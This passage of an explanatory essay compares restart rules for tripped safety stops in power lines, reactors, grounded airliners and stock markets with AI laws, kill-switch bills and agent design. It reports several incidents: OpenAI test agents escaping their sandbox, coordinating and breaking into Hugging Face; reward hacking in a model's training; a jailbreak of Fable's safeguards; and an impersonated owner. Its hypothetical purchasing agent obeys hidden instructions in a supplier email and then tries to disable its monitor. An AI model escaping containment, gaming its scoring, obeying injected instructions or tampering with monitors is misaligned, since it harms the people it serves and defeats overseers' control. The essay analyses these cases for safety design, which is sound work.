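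The 7% halt fired on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. In 2021, a working group that included the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. The exchanges were partly judging their own system, and there is no way to observe how the market would have behaved that month without the halts.

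China had a much worse experience. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both limits tripped on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market reached the second limit within about two minutes of reopening and closed after roughly 15 minutes of total trading. The regulator suspended the scheme that night, after four trading days, and said its harm had outweighed its benefits.

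The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt traps them and so push the price towards the limit. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so a small further fall after the first halt was enough to trigger the second. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, uses a mathematical model to show that the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile and, as they near the limit, more likely to reach it. The Chinese episode alone is weak evidence of this effect, since the market tripped on only two days and might have fallen sharply on both without any halts.

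People who use an AI agent could create a magnet effect too. If they know the agent stops at a daily spending limit, they may hurry to submit jobs before it gets there, and so trigger the shutdown earlier. The effect would be weaker where only the operator can see how close the agent is to its limit, unlike in a stock market, where everyone can watch the index.

### Airliners grounded until someone proves a fix

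In January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787 in Boston, and another overheated nine days later on a flight in Japan. The FAA grounded the American fleet the same day, and other countries followed. The FAA's order had no end date, and before flying the planes again, operators had to modify the battery system or take other action, using a method the agency had approved.

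The 787 returned to service that April, although nobody knew for certain why the batteries had failed. Boeing added insulation between the cells, tightened the charging limits and put the battery in a steel enclosure that vented smoke outside the aircraft. American investigators later attributed the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell, but never conclusively established what caused the short circuit. In January 2014, a cell in another 787 overheated on the ground in Tokyo, and the new enclosure contained the damage.

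The 737 MAX shows what can happen when regulators allow flights before a fix exists. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA sent pilots instructions for handling the problem but left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a software fix, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the type three days later.

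This time the agency refused to set a date for the aircraft's return, and the grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors and acted only once for each event. Pilots had to train in a simulator, and every stored aircraft needed a test flight before it could carry passengers.

Grounding a whole fleet makes sense because a design fault affects every aircraft of the type. Instances of an AI agent likewise share a model, so a fault in the model requires a broader stop than a fault in one instance's memory. Proving the repair would be harder than it was for Boeing, whose engineers could specify what the new flight software should do with each sensor reading. Retraining a language model to remove one behaviour can alter others that nobody thought to test.

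### When a retry is worth the risk

| System | Who may restart it | Evidence needed | After repeated trips | Can it reset itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace circuit | Any employee after a verified overload, otherwise a qualified person | The circuit is safe | Examination and repair after one reset | The rule covers only manual resets |
| Aircraft breaker in flight | The captain, or crew following a procedure | The flight needs the system | Europe recommends one reset, the US sets no number | Only inside protected equipment |
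| Guarded machine | The person at the reset control | Nobody is in danger and the safeguards work | No fixed limit | Only if no hazard can exist |
| Reactor | A manager, after two reviewers agree | Cause, repair and a correct shutdown | A recurring cause goes to independent review | No |
| Overhead power line | The recloser, then a crew after lockout | None before lockout | Lockout after a set number | Yes, unless disabled |
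| US stock market | The exchanges, on a timer | None | The 20% limit closes the day | Yes |
| Grounded airliner | The regulator | An approved fix | Stays grounded | No |

Most of these rules are consistent with the test from the invoice example, which allows a blind reset when L < D × (1 − q)/q. Here L is the harm from restarting a faulty system, D is the harm from leaving a sound one off, and q is the probability that the fault is real.

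For a recloser, q is roughly the chance that the next attempt will fail. On Westinghouse's figures, judging each attempt separately, the first is worthwhile if L is below 5D, the second if L is below 1.5D, and the third only if L is below 0.27D. In wet weather, sending current into a fault for a fraction of a second usually does little harm compared with leaving a town dark until a crew arrives. On a hot, windy day, L includes the chance of a bushfire, so even the first attempt may not be worthwhile, although the line and the recloser are the same. With an underground cable, q is higher, and utilities give up retries there too.

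The formula also explains why reactors need a review before restarting, since L could include a damaged core. It explains the captain's exception too, because leaving a vital system off in flight may be as dangerous as a fire, which makes D very large.

Stock markets fit this pattern less well. Restarting a market during a panic can be expensive, as it was in China, yet trading resumes after a set time without any evidence that the panic is over. An exchange has no fault to repair, and if it waited for proof that the panic had ended, it might never reopen. Exchanges use timers because nobody can produce that proof, which is a poor reason to use one for an agent whose logs somebody could read.

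The 787 is a different kind of exception, because it returned to service without proof that the cause of its battery fires had been eliminated. A steel enclosure around the battery reduced the harm another failure could do, which lowered L but left much of q uncertain. A spending cap on an agent's payment key also limits harm, but the enclosure could contain any battery fire of a known size, while an agent may do harm in a way the cap doesn't cover.

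The 737 MAX is the clearest exception, because it kept flying without a fix for more than four months even though another failure was bound to be catastrophic. Salem's reactor also restarted before anyone had shown that its automatic stop worked. In both cases, regulators demanded proof only after a second failure, so the strict rules in the table partly reflect lessons learned too late. The rules are also weak evidence about the best number of retries or reviewers, because regulators rarely test one restart rule against another.

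An agent's L can also change between the trip and the restart. Suppose an agent can only summarise invoices when it trips, and someone gives it a key to pay them while it is stopped. A retry that would have been harmless before could now empty an account. Utilities face the same problem as the weather changes, so they adjust the recloser's settings by season. But an agent's permissions can change in a minute, and the person who resets it may not know they have changed.

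## What do laws and AI developers require before a stopped AI system runs again?

AI law has almost no equivalent to the restart rules for reactors or airliners. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, but none of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

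The survey leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, that govern older activities now using AI. An agent that controlled part of a reactor would presumably still face the NRC's restart rules, but no comparable rules apply to an agent that pays invoices.

### The seven binding laws

| Law | Who can stop what | Nearest thing to a restart condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A company suspends its use of a high-risk system; authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall | The system complies, or no longer presents the risk |
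| California AI Transparency Act | A provider revokes the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI content | None |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | The provider stops illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | The provider makes corrections |
| China's human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider limits or stops a service with a major security threat; regulators can stop it too | The provider makes corrections |
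| Korea's informatization act | The head of any central government agency requests an emergency shutdown | None |
| Korea's AI act | The science minister orders a company to cease or correct a violation | The company corrects the violation |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers suspend or recall a system after a serious incident; agencies can require it | Agencies may require a reassessment |

The last column is inferred from the wording of each law, and it slightly weakens Perez's finding. When a minister orders a company to stop until it has fixed a violation, the fix is in effect the restart condition. But none of the seven laws requires anyone to establish the cause or to carry out the two-person review that reactors have needed since Salem. A system can also comply with the EU Act and still be dangerous, a case the Act covers in a separate article.

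The clearest restart rule Perez describes is in the PAUSE Act, a California bill that never became law. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. This is a lockout on the second trip, much like the American workplace rule for circuit breakers. It would have stopped only that user's conversation, and the moderator would have worked for the company that ran the chatbot.

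Restart rules matter only after somebody has stopped a system, which is uncommon. Perez had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents (80%). Stops were more common, at 32%, in the 120 incidents in which the system acted over several steps with little supervision.

In 35 of those 120, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had built or authorised one. The gap was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. The 30 included 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents, too few to learn much from about agents that pay invoices. The database also records mainly harms, so it probably misses many stops that worked early enough to prevent harm.

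### The stop button in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to enable the people overseeing it to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, and Article 14 has no rule on how a system leaves one.

The same article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance, before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt. This safeguard is like the reactor's, but the article does not require it before anyone restarts a system that has gone wrong.

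The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. A deployer with reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend that use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Arguably the duty lasts as long as the reason for concern does, but the deployer decides whether that reason remains. As Perez points out, deployers can't inspect the model and have to rely on its provider's account. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so a reviewer would have some evidence.

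Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), that amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, gives the new dates:

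- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment;
- **2 August 2028** for AI built into regulated products.

The invoice agent would probably belong to neither group. The Commission already has a separate power to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power also has no restart conditions.

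Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. A standard still in development, on logging, transparency and human oversight, would be a natural place to set out who may restart a system and what they need to check.

A non-binding guide to human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends having a way to deactivate a system immediately and a business continuity plan to restore the process the system supports. One of its examples is granting social aid, which staff could presumably do by hand while the AI stays off. Such a plan reduces the disruption from leaving a system off when nothing is wrong with it, which also reduces the pressure to reset.

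The guide also suggests a "forced error" mode for test environments, in which the system deliberately produces a wrong output, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, to test whether the doctor notices. An operator could test the people who approve restarts in the same way, by showing them records of agents with known faults.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from providing them to others. Those companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

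The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The response would have to be proportionate. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving its work to an earlier version.

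After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance by audit or inspection. This confirms that the system stopped, which Salem's staff failed to check in 1983, but not that anybody has found or repaired the fault.

The bill has no time limit on an order and no restart conditions. It does include an appeal, but the timetable suits a company that thinks the order was wrong, not one that has since fixed the problem:

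| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides, with no answer counting as a refusal | 5 days after the request |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

If a company finds the fault in week two and repairs it in week three, the 48 hours have already passed, and the court would be reviewing the order, not the repair. The company would have to persuade the Secretary to lift the order, and the bill sets no standard for that decision.

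A company that restarts a stopped system without permission could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the fine would be a strong deterrent. But a product with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue brings in more each day than the maximum fine.

The bill was still in committee in September, according to Hall. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

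### Newer proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues list other recent proposals for AI kill switches, including an executive order that California's governor issued on 18 September 2026, Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean. They suggest questions for officials to answer before ordering a shutdown, such as where the incident is coming from and how to verify that the shutdown worked. Their questions all concern stopping the system. A further question would be what the official needs to see before letting it run again.

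*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in Transformer, describes three broader proposals that were before Congress in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This resembles the rule for a grounded airliner, but it would apply to restarting a stopped system only if the stop cancelled the earlier approval.

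### What happens if nobody acts

A restart rule also needs a default, because the people responsible may disagree, lack evidence or be slow. Perez proposes that emergency stop orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. In each order, the authority would give its reasons, the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them.

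By contrast, proposed licensed chips, like the chips Nitzberg suggests, would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed their licence.

| | Expiring stop order | Renewable licence |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The system may run again | The system stops |
| Who has to make a case | The authority | The operator |
| Likely mistake | A faulty system returns | A sound system stops |

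An expiring order protects companies and their users from a government that stops a system without good reason and then does nothing. But like a self-resetting cut-out, it lets the system run again whether or not anyone has repaired the fault. Perez's restart conditions are meant to prevent this, but they leave a gap if the order expires before anyone has certified that they have been met. A law could close the gap by letting the order expire only for companies that have supplied the evidence the authority asked for.

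A licence avoids that problem but causes false trips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each needs a message every minute to keep running, and one message in a million goes missing. About 144 chips would stop wrongly each day. This would almost never happen if a chip stopped only after three missed messages in a row and the losses were independent. But a failure at the authority that sends the messages would still stop all 100,000 chips at once.

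Longer licences make such failures less likely to matter, but they also delay a deliberate stop. With a 30-day licence, refusing renewal would take 15 days on average to take effect, so the authority would also need a faster way to stop the system. Perez adds that the arrangement depends on who decides on renewal and what evidence they have. Requiring renewal provides no check if the regulator renews every licence automatically.

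The EU AI Act already has a narrow rule on stopping, which covers police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They must request authorisation within 48 hours. If the judge or official refuses, they must stop that use at once and delete the personal data linked to it. The police can still use the system on another case, but the deletion is permanent.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back

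The best-documented restart of a deployed AI system took place at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. In Fable, classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

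Anthropic received the directive on foreign nationals at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and withdrew both models from everyone as a result. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted the next day.

The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It still trained a new classifier to block the method, and Perez reports that the government validated the fix. By 26 June, the government had begun to loosen the restrictions on Mythos. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the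 controls, in a notice that Willison also quotes. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

This restart had several features that the laws lack: a specific fault, a repair, a check by someone other than the company and a return in stages. But the repair addressed only one known method, and others may still work. Outsiders also could not judge whether the government had asked for the right thing, because it never published the directive or its legal basis. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce", which suggests that negotiation played a part as well as evidence.

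Officials ordered this stop after learning of a weakness, whereas an agent's automatic trip fires when a measurement crosses a limit. The officials' stop also removed two whole models from every user. An operator who stops one invoice agent won't have a government department checking the repair, but could still copy the sequence by naming the fault, having someone independent test the fix and restoring the agent's permissions gradually.

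### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its systems, but the decision to run them again elsewhere was OpenAI's. Similarly, a bank can block a payment from a faulty invoice agent but cannot stop the agent from trying another route.

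OpenAI's first account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Five weeks later, on 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an independent investigation. According to Perez's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

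A repair based on the first account might have fixed one agent's behaviour but left the agents able to communicate. The five weeks are also a problem for stop orders that expire. If an order lasted 14 days, a regulator would have had to renew it twice before reading either report, relying mostly on evidence from the company it was regulating.

### Pauses in training

Resuming training differs from restoring a deployed model, whose weights stay fixed until somebody changes them. Training keeps changing the model, so a fault in the training process can affect the model it produces. Because a training pause doesn't deprive customers of a service, it is easier to prolong but harder for outsiders to notice.

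Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published policies on when they would hold back a model. Anthropic's commits it to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, and Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a model before release. Only OpenAI's has something like a restart condition. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. This condition requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, which is easier than showing that they work. Perez notes that none of the three policies covers a model that is already running.

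OpenAI came close to using that rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. Development continued. The paused work could resume once it met the new controls, but OpenAI both set that condition and judged whether its teams had met it.

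On 18 August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. A longer list of changes accompanied the next pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the new arrangements:

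- frontier training runs without live internet access;
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses;
- the central Control Room system can halt a job's output;
- a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release;
- the company prepares safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

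Removing internet access directly addresses what triggered the pause. Like the 787's battery enclosure, it contains the problem rather than repairing it, because it limits what a misbehaving model can reach without changing why the model misbehaves. But unlike a battery, a model can look for a way out, so the continual testing is important, though it depends on models finding weaknesses that a similar model might try to use.

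OpenAI decided on both the pause and the restart, and the public account of them comes from OpenAI itself. Anthropic gave outsiders even less information about two earlier interruptions, which it did not disclose until 31 August. In February, it returned the training of a model called Mythos Preview to an earlier point after discovering reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. In April, it froze the environments it used for reinforcement learning. Returning to an earlier copy is closer to replacing a part than resetting a breaker, but for months nobody outside the company could ask whether the earlier copy was sound.

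Vermeer, the RAND scientist, tells Hall that incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a company that shuts down a system loses money and its position against competitors. The company also decides when to restart, so the same losses give it a reason to end a stop early.

One remedy is to let outsiders see the evidence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. The arrangement rests on contracts, not law, so the evaluators could publicly report that a restart was premature but would have no legal power to prevent it.

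## How could resettable and single-use stops be combined for AI agents?

Some water heaters already combine resettable and single-use stops. Dometic's *L.P. Gas Water Heater*, the manual for a motor-home heater, describes all three classes in one appliance. The thermostat switches the heat off and on all day. If the thermostat fails and the water overheats, a manually reset cut-out locks the heater off. A single-use thermal link melts if the burner's flame or heat reaches it, and the heater won't run again until someone replaces the link.

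### Why the limits come in that order

The Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* gives temperatures for a similar arrangement in houses with a sealed hot-water tank. A thermostat keeps the water at around 60 °C, hot enough to prevent Legionella bacteria. If the water gets too hot, a cut-out that cannot reset itself trips, and then a relief valve opens, normally at no more than 90 °C. The water must never exceed 100 °C, because a sealed tank that overheats can explode.

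Therm-O-Disc's *36T Series Snap-Action Temperature Controls*, a bulletin for a switch sold in self-resetting, manually reset and single-use versions, warns that the contacts can stick closed at the end of a switch's life. The main American ratings for the three versions are 100,000 operations, 6,000 and one, respectively. A thermostat that cycles 20 times a day would reach 100,000 in under 14 years. If its contacts stick closed, the water heats past 60 °C until the cut-out stops the heating. If the cut-out fails too, the relief valve releases energy, as hot water, at least as fast as the heater can add it.

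Each device therefore acts only after the one below it has failed. If the cut-out were set lower than the thermostat, it would trip every day and the owner would learn to reset it without checking why. If the relief valve opened before the cut-out tripped, the heater would keep running while hot water poured down the drain. The order also explains the reset rules, because a tripped cut-out is evidence of a broken thermostat and somebody has to investigate.

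Heater makers disagree about how permanent the overheating stop should be. In a service manual for motor-home heaters, Atwood (2003) describes a "one-shot" cut-off that opens permanently at 190 °F (88 °C). The cut-off in *Power Vented Gas Fired Water Heater* operates above 200 °F (93 °C). After either one fires, the owner must replace the entire gas control. In Atwood's heaters, that control contains the thermostat, so replacing it also removes the part most likely to have caused the overheating. Replacing a stopped agent with another that has the same configuration does not remove the likely cause of the problem.

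Dometic's thermal link responds to stray flame, for example when a wasps' nest blocks the burner tube, rather than to hotter water. An agent's faults are more like these separate hazards than like points on one temperature scale. Water has to pass 60 °C to reach 90 °C, but an agent can delete a database without ever exceeding its spending limit. No single measurement can rank the agent's stops by severity, so the operator has to decide how difficult the reset should be for each kind of trip.

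### Who may clear the stop

The person who runs the agent can reset a stop fastest and knows the work best, but is under the most pressure to restart the agent. Separate safety staff face less pressure, but they need to understand the job and be reachable when a stop fires. Having someone awake at all hours takes about five full-time people, because a week has 168 hours and one person works about 40. An on-call rota is cheaper but slower. An outside contractor is even harder to pressure, but the company has to share confidential records and wait for an answer.

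Two-person approval helps if both people inspect the agent. For the invoice agent, restarting after an inspection was better than leaving it off only if the inspection found more than about 83% of real faults. Two reviewers who each find 60% would together find 84%, provided that their mistakes are independent. If the second reviewer copies the first half the time, they would together find only 72%. Giving the reviewers different evidence makes copying harder, so one could read the agent's logs while the other calls the supplier. Two-person approval also takes longer. If each reviewer independently answers within an hour 80% of the time, both do so only 64% of the time.

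### What a reset should require

A minimum wait gives panic time to pass, but a timer can run out while the danger remains. Therm-O-Disc's manually reset switch makes the wait depend on temperature instead. In the maker's example, a switch that opens at about 99 °C cannot be reset until it has cooled to 38 °C. An agent's reset could likewise be blocked until the payment service confirms that it rejects the old key and someone has listed the pending requests. Any wait also delays the return of an agent that has nothing wrong with it. Therm-O-Disc sells a washer, at extra cost, that allows a reset at a higher temperature, evidently because some heater makers find the cooling period too long.

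The same switch is not trip-free, so a person who holds the button down can keep the contacts closed during a fault. A standing approval, such as an instruction to clear every spending trip tonight, likewise lets an agent keep running during a fault. To prevent this, each approval can apply to one named trip and then expire.

Requiring operators to write down the cause of a shutdown before they reset an agent encourages them to look for one. Dometic tells owners to find and correct the cause of overheating, let the water cool, and leave the switch off for 30 seconds before turning it on again, but the switch works the same way whether or not they have investigated. GE Appliances says a qualified technician should reset the cut-out on one of its heaters, which also depends on the owner's cooperation. An agent's reset form can at least reject a blank answer. People in a hurry will type "false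 alarm", so it is better to require evidence that can be checked, such as the stock records that explain an unusual order. This takes the operator longer, and some genuine causes won't fit the form.

### What comes back after the stop

As with the invoice agent, a partial restart or a lower spending cap limits the harm if the reset was a mistake. Either one also delays the return to full service, and a weekend without incidents is weak evidence that the fault is fixed if it lies in an ability the agent no longer has.

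A lockout after repeated trips gives the operator a second chance to catch a fault that the first review missed. Dometic's heater tries three times to light its burner and then locks out. The main drawback, as with the invoice agent, is that a harmless but persistent cause can keep tripping the stop until it locks out an agent that is working properly.

If the rules allow a replacement only with a changed configuration, the team can't launch an identical copy. The team could still get around the rule by changing one word of the instructions, so a reviewer has to agree that the change addresses the cause of the shutdown. When nobody can find the cause, this rule may keep a sound agent out of service for weeks.

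Permissions that lapse unless someone renews them protect against faults that don't trigger an automatic stop. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, repeats an account of a research system with four agents, two of which messaged each other in a loop for eleven days. Every health check was normal, and nobody noticed until the $47,000 bill arrived, which came to about $4,300 a day. A permission that expired each evening would have ended the loop on the first day, unless someone had renewed it without looking at the spending. The drawback is that an agent that is working properly also stops whenever someone forgets to renew its permission.

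Permissions can also last for a single task. SiliconANGLE reports that an identity product from the security company CrowdStrike gives an agent access only until its task ends, and never more access than the person who started it has. That alone might not have helped with the looping agents, because their task never ended, so a task-based permission also needs a time limit.

### Keeping the agent and impostors away from the reset

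The agent's program must be able to read the stop flag but not change it. Hemingway keeps the flag outside the agent for this reason. In Hemingway's first code sample, however, the agent can run if the flag is missing, so deleting the flag also clears the stop. The same article recommends systems that "fail closed", meaning they stop when something is missing. TechTarget likewise recommends that an agent switch to a locked, blocked or limited mode if it loses contact with the system that controls it. With that default, a network fault will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly.

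An impostor can ask for a reset as easily as for a shutdown. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, the agent Ash accepted a stranger as its owner after the stranger copied the owner's display name. To guard against this, a reset service can require a signature from a physical security key issued to a named person. The approval also has to go through a channel the agent cannot use, because a purchasing agent that reads the department's inbox could open an approval link sent there. People lose physical keys, so the company needs a spare, which a thief could also use.

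### Keeping essential work going

A fallback keeps the most important work going while the agent is off. It might be a simple program without AI or an employee with a list of suppliers' phone numbers. Having one reduces the pressure on the operator and can change whether a resettable or single-use stop is the right choice.

Suppose a weekend without a purchasing agent costs $6,000 in late deliveries, or $800 with a fallback, and restarting a faulty agent would do about $25,000 of harm. If one trip in twelve is real, as with the invoice agent, a blind reset is cheaper than leaving the agent off only if the harm is below about 11 times the cost of the stoppage. That limit is about $67,000 without the fallback and $8,900 with it, so a blind reset is cheaper only without the fallback.

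The fallback costs money to maintain and can hide the stop. Dometic's heater can run on gas and electricity at once. If the gas side locks out while the electric side is working, the warning lamp stays off, and the owner may notice only that the water takes longer to heat. An agent's stop should therefore set off an alarm even if the service seems to be running normally.

### A purchasing agent on a Friday evening

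Consider a catering supplier with 300 employees. Its purchasing agent reads stock levels, sends and pays for orders, and answers suppliers' emails. An ordinary rate limit, which clears itself like a thermostat, holds the agent to 20 orders an hour. Three other triggers can stop it completely:

| Trip | What sets it off | Reset class | Who decides | Conditions for returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
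| Spending | Over $50,000 of orders in an hour | Manual reset, with a lockout on the second trip in a week | On-call operator | 30-minute wait, a checkable cause, then a $10,000 cap until Monday |
| Data access | An attempt to open payroll or suppliers' bank details | Lockout | Security officer and finance controller together | Known cause, new credentials, checked memory |
| Monitor tampering | An attempt to change its own logs or triggers | Single-use | Outside reviewer | Replacement with a changed configuration |

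When any of them fires, a conventional program revokes the agent's keys, holds its queued orders and copies its memory and logs.

Tampering triggers the single-use stop because any inspection would depend on records that the agent may have altered. The agent also has no ordinary reason to write to its monitor, so false trips should be rare. But if tampering occurs in 1 session out of 100,000 and the trigger catches 90% of it, nine in ten trips will be real only if the trigger fires in no more than one in a million sessions without tampering. A software update that moved the log files could quickly push false trips above that rate.

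At 6:40 p.m. on a Friday in November, the agent is ordering packaging for the holiday season. It has sent 11 orders worth $46,200 when a twelfth, for $6,500, would take it over the hourly limit. The spending trip fires and holds that order and two others, worth $15,500 in all. A simple reordering program takes over the ordering of a short list of essentials, in fixed quantities from regular suppliers.

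The on-call operator compares the orders with the warehouse's seasonal plan, which the agent cannot edit, and they match. At 7:15 the operator enters the plan's reference number as the cause, releases the three held orders and clears the stop. The agent works under the $10,000 cap until Monday, when the head of purchasing applies for a higher seasonal limit. The false trip took up 35 minutes of the agent's time and part of the operator's evening. Releasing the held orders removed what set off the trip, so another trip that weekend would be stronger evidence of a real fault.

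Now suppose the time and amounts are the same, but the cause is fraud. An email from a supposed new supplier contained hidden instructions, and the agent has paid that supplier $46,200 for packaging. The stop cannot bring that money back. A careful operator sees that the supplier isn't in the seasonal plan, leaves the agent off and calls the security officer.

A tired operator enters the plan's number without comparing the suppliers. The form accepts it because the orders are for packaging, which is all it checks. The operator releases the held orders and the agent resumes. The cap limits the additional payments from this mistake to $25,500. At 8:10 the agent, still following the email, tries to open the list of suppliers' bank details. This sets off the data-access trip, which the operator cannot clear.

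On Saturday the security officer and the finance controller find the email. They run the saved copy of the agent in isolation with dummy accounts, and the copy tries to switch off its dummy monitor. The company treats this as a tampering trip and retires the configuration. The reordering program handles the essentials and a human buyer does the rest until a replacement agent starts work on Wednesday. The replacement cannot pay a new supplier until a person has approved the account.

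The scheme could still have failed if the email had asked for many small orders instead, because the agent could have stayed below $50,000 an hour without triggering a stop. The orders would then have continued until the agent's permission expired or someone noticed them in the accounts.

### What existing tools offer for a restart

Cohorte AI's monitoring tool can stop one session, one agent or every agent. The commands that kill one agent or all agents accept a reason, which the tool stores and includes in compliance reports. The documented revive commands don't accept a reason, and the documentation doesn't describe a second approver, a waiting period or reduced permissions for revived agents. It advises users to test the revive commands regularly, because a stopped agent causes an outage if nobody knows how to restart it.

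Claude Code's automatic mode leaves the decision to the user, who is also waiting for the work. Hemingway tests a pause built with LangGraph, an open-source agent framework, that ends only when a person approves. In SiliconANGLE's article, which discusses the Hugging Face attack, a CrowdStrike representative said the company had no kill switch for rogue agents. In November, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced one, describing it as quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for containing agents.

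TechTarget gives examples with more definite restart conditions. An agent that misroutes payments stays blocked until the company restores the last configuration known to work and finishes investigating. An agent whose permissions have grown too broad loses them all, and someone must reauthorise its access. TechTarget presents these as ways to use a kill switch, not as features of a particular product.

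### Complexity, routine and severity

Extra layers add parts that can fail, sometimes together. In GE Appliances' heater, the thermostat and the cut-out are a single unit in contact with the tank, so a loose fit could affect both. In its handbook, the Scottish Government asks for at least two independent safety devices in addition to the thermostat. Similarly, the purchasing agent's three triggers should not all read the same log, because the agent could disable all three by altering that log.

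The same program carries out the stop whichever trigger fires, so most of the scheme's complexity is in the rules for clearing a stop. Because those rules require several people, a company with one administrator might do better with two classes, one for stops the administrator can clear and one for stops that must wait for an outside contractor.

Approvals can also become routine, as they did for Claude Code's users. The Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who have to respond. If the spending trip fires every day, the company should correct the limit before it adds more approvers. Very rare trips are also a problem, because a security officer who handles one a year gets little practice.

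Testing the reviewers with planted faults would give them practice, but a small company would learn slowly from the results. If reviewers caught all six planted faults, their true detection rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. They would have to catch 17 in a row to support the 83% detection rate that the invoice agent's inspection needed.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can judge how severe a fault is at the moment the stop trips. At 6:40 on Friday, the seasonal order and the fraud looked the same. If the company sets the reset classes in advance, the operator doesn't have to guess. The Partnership on AI's monitoring criteria could help the company choose those classes.

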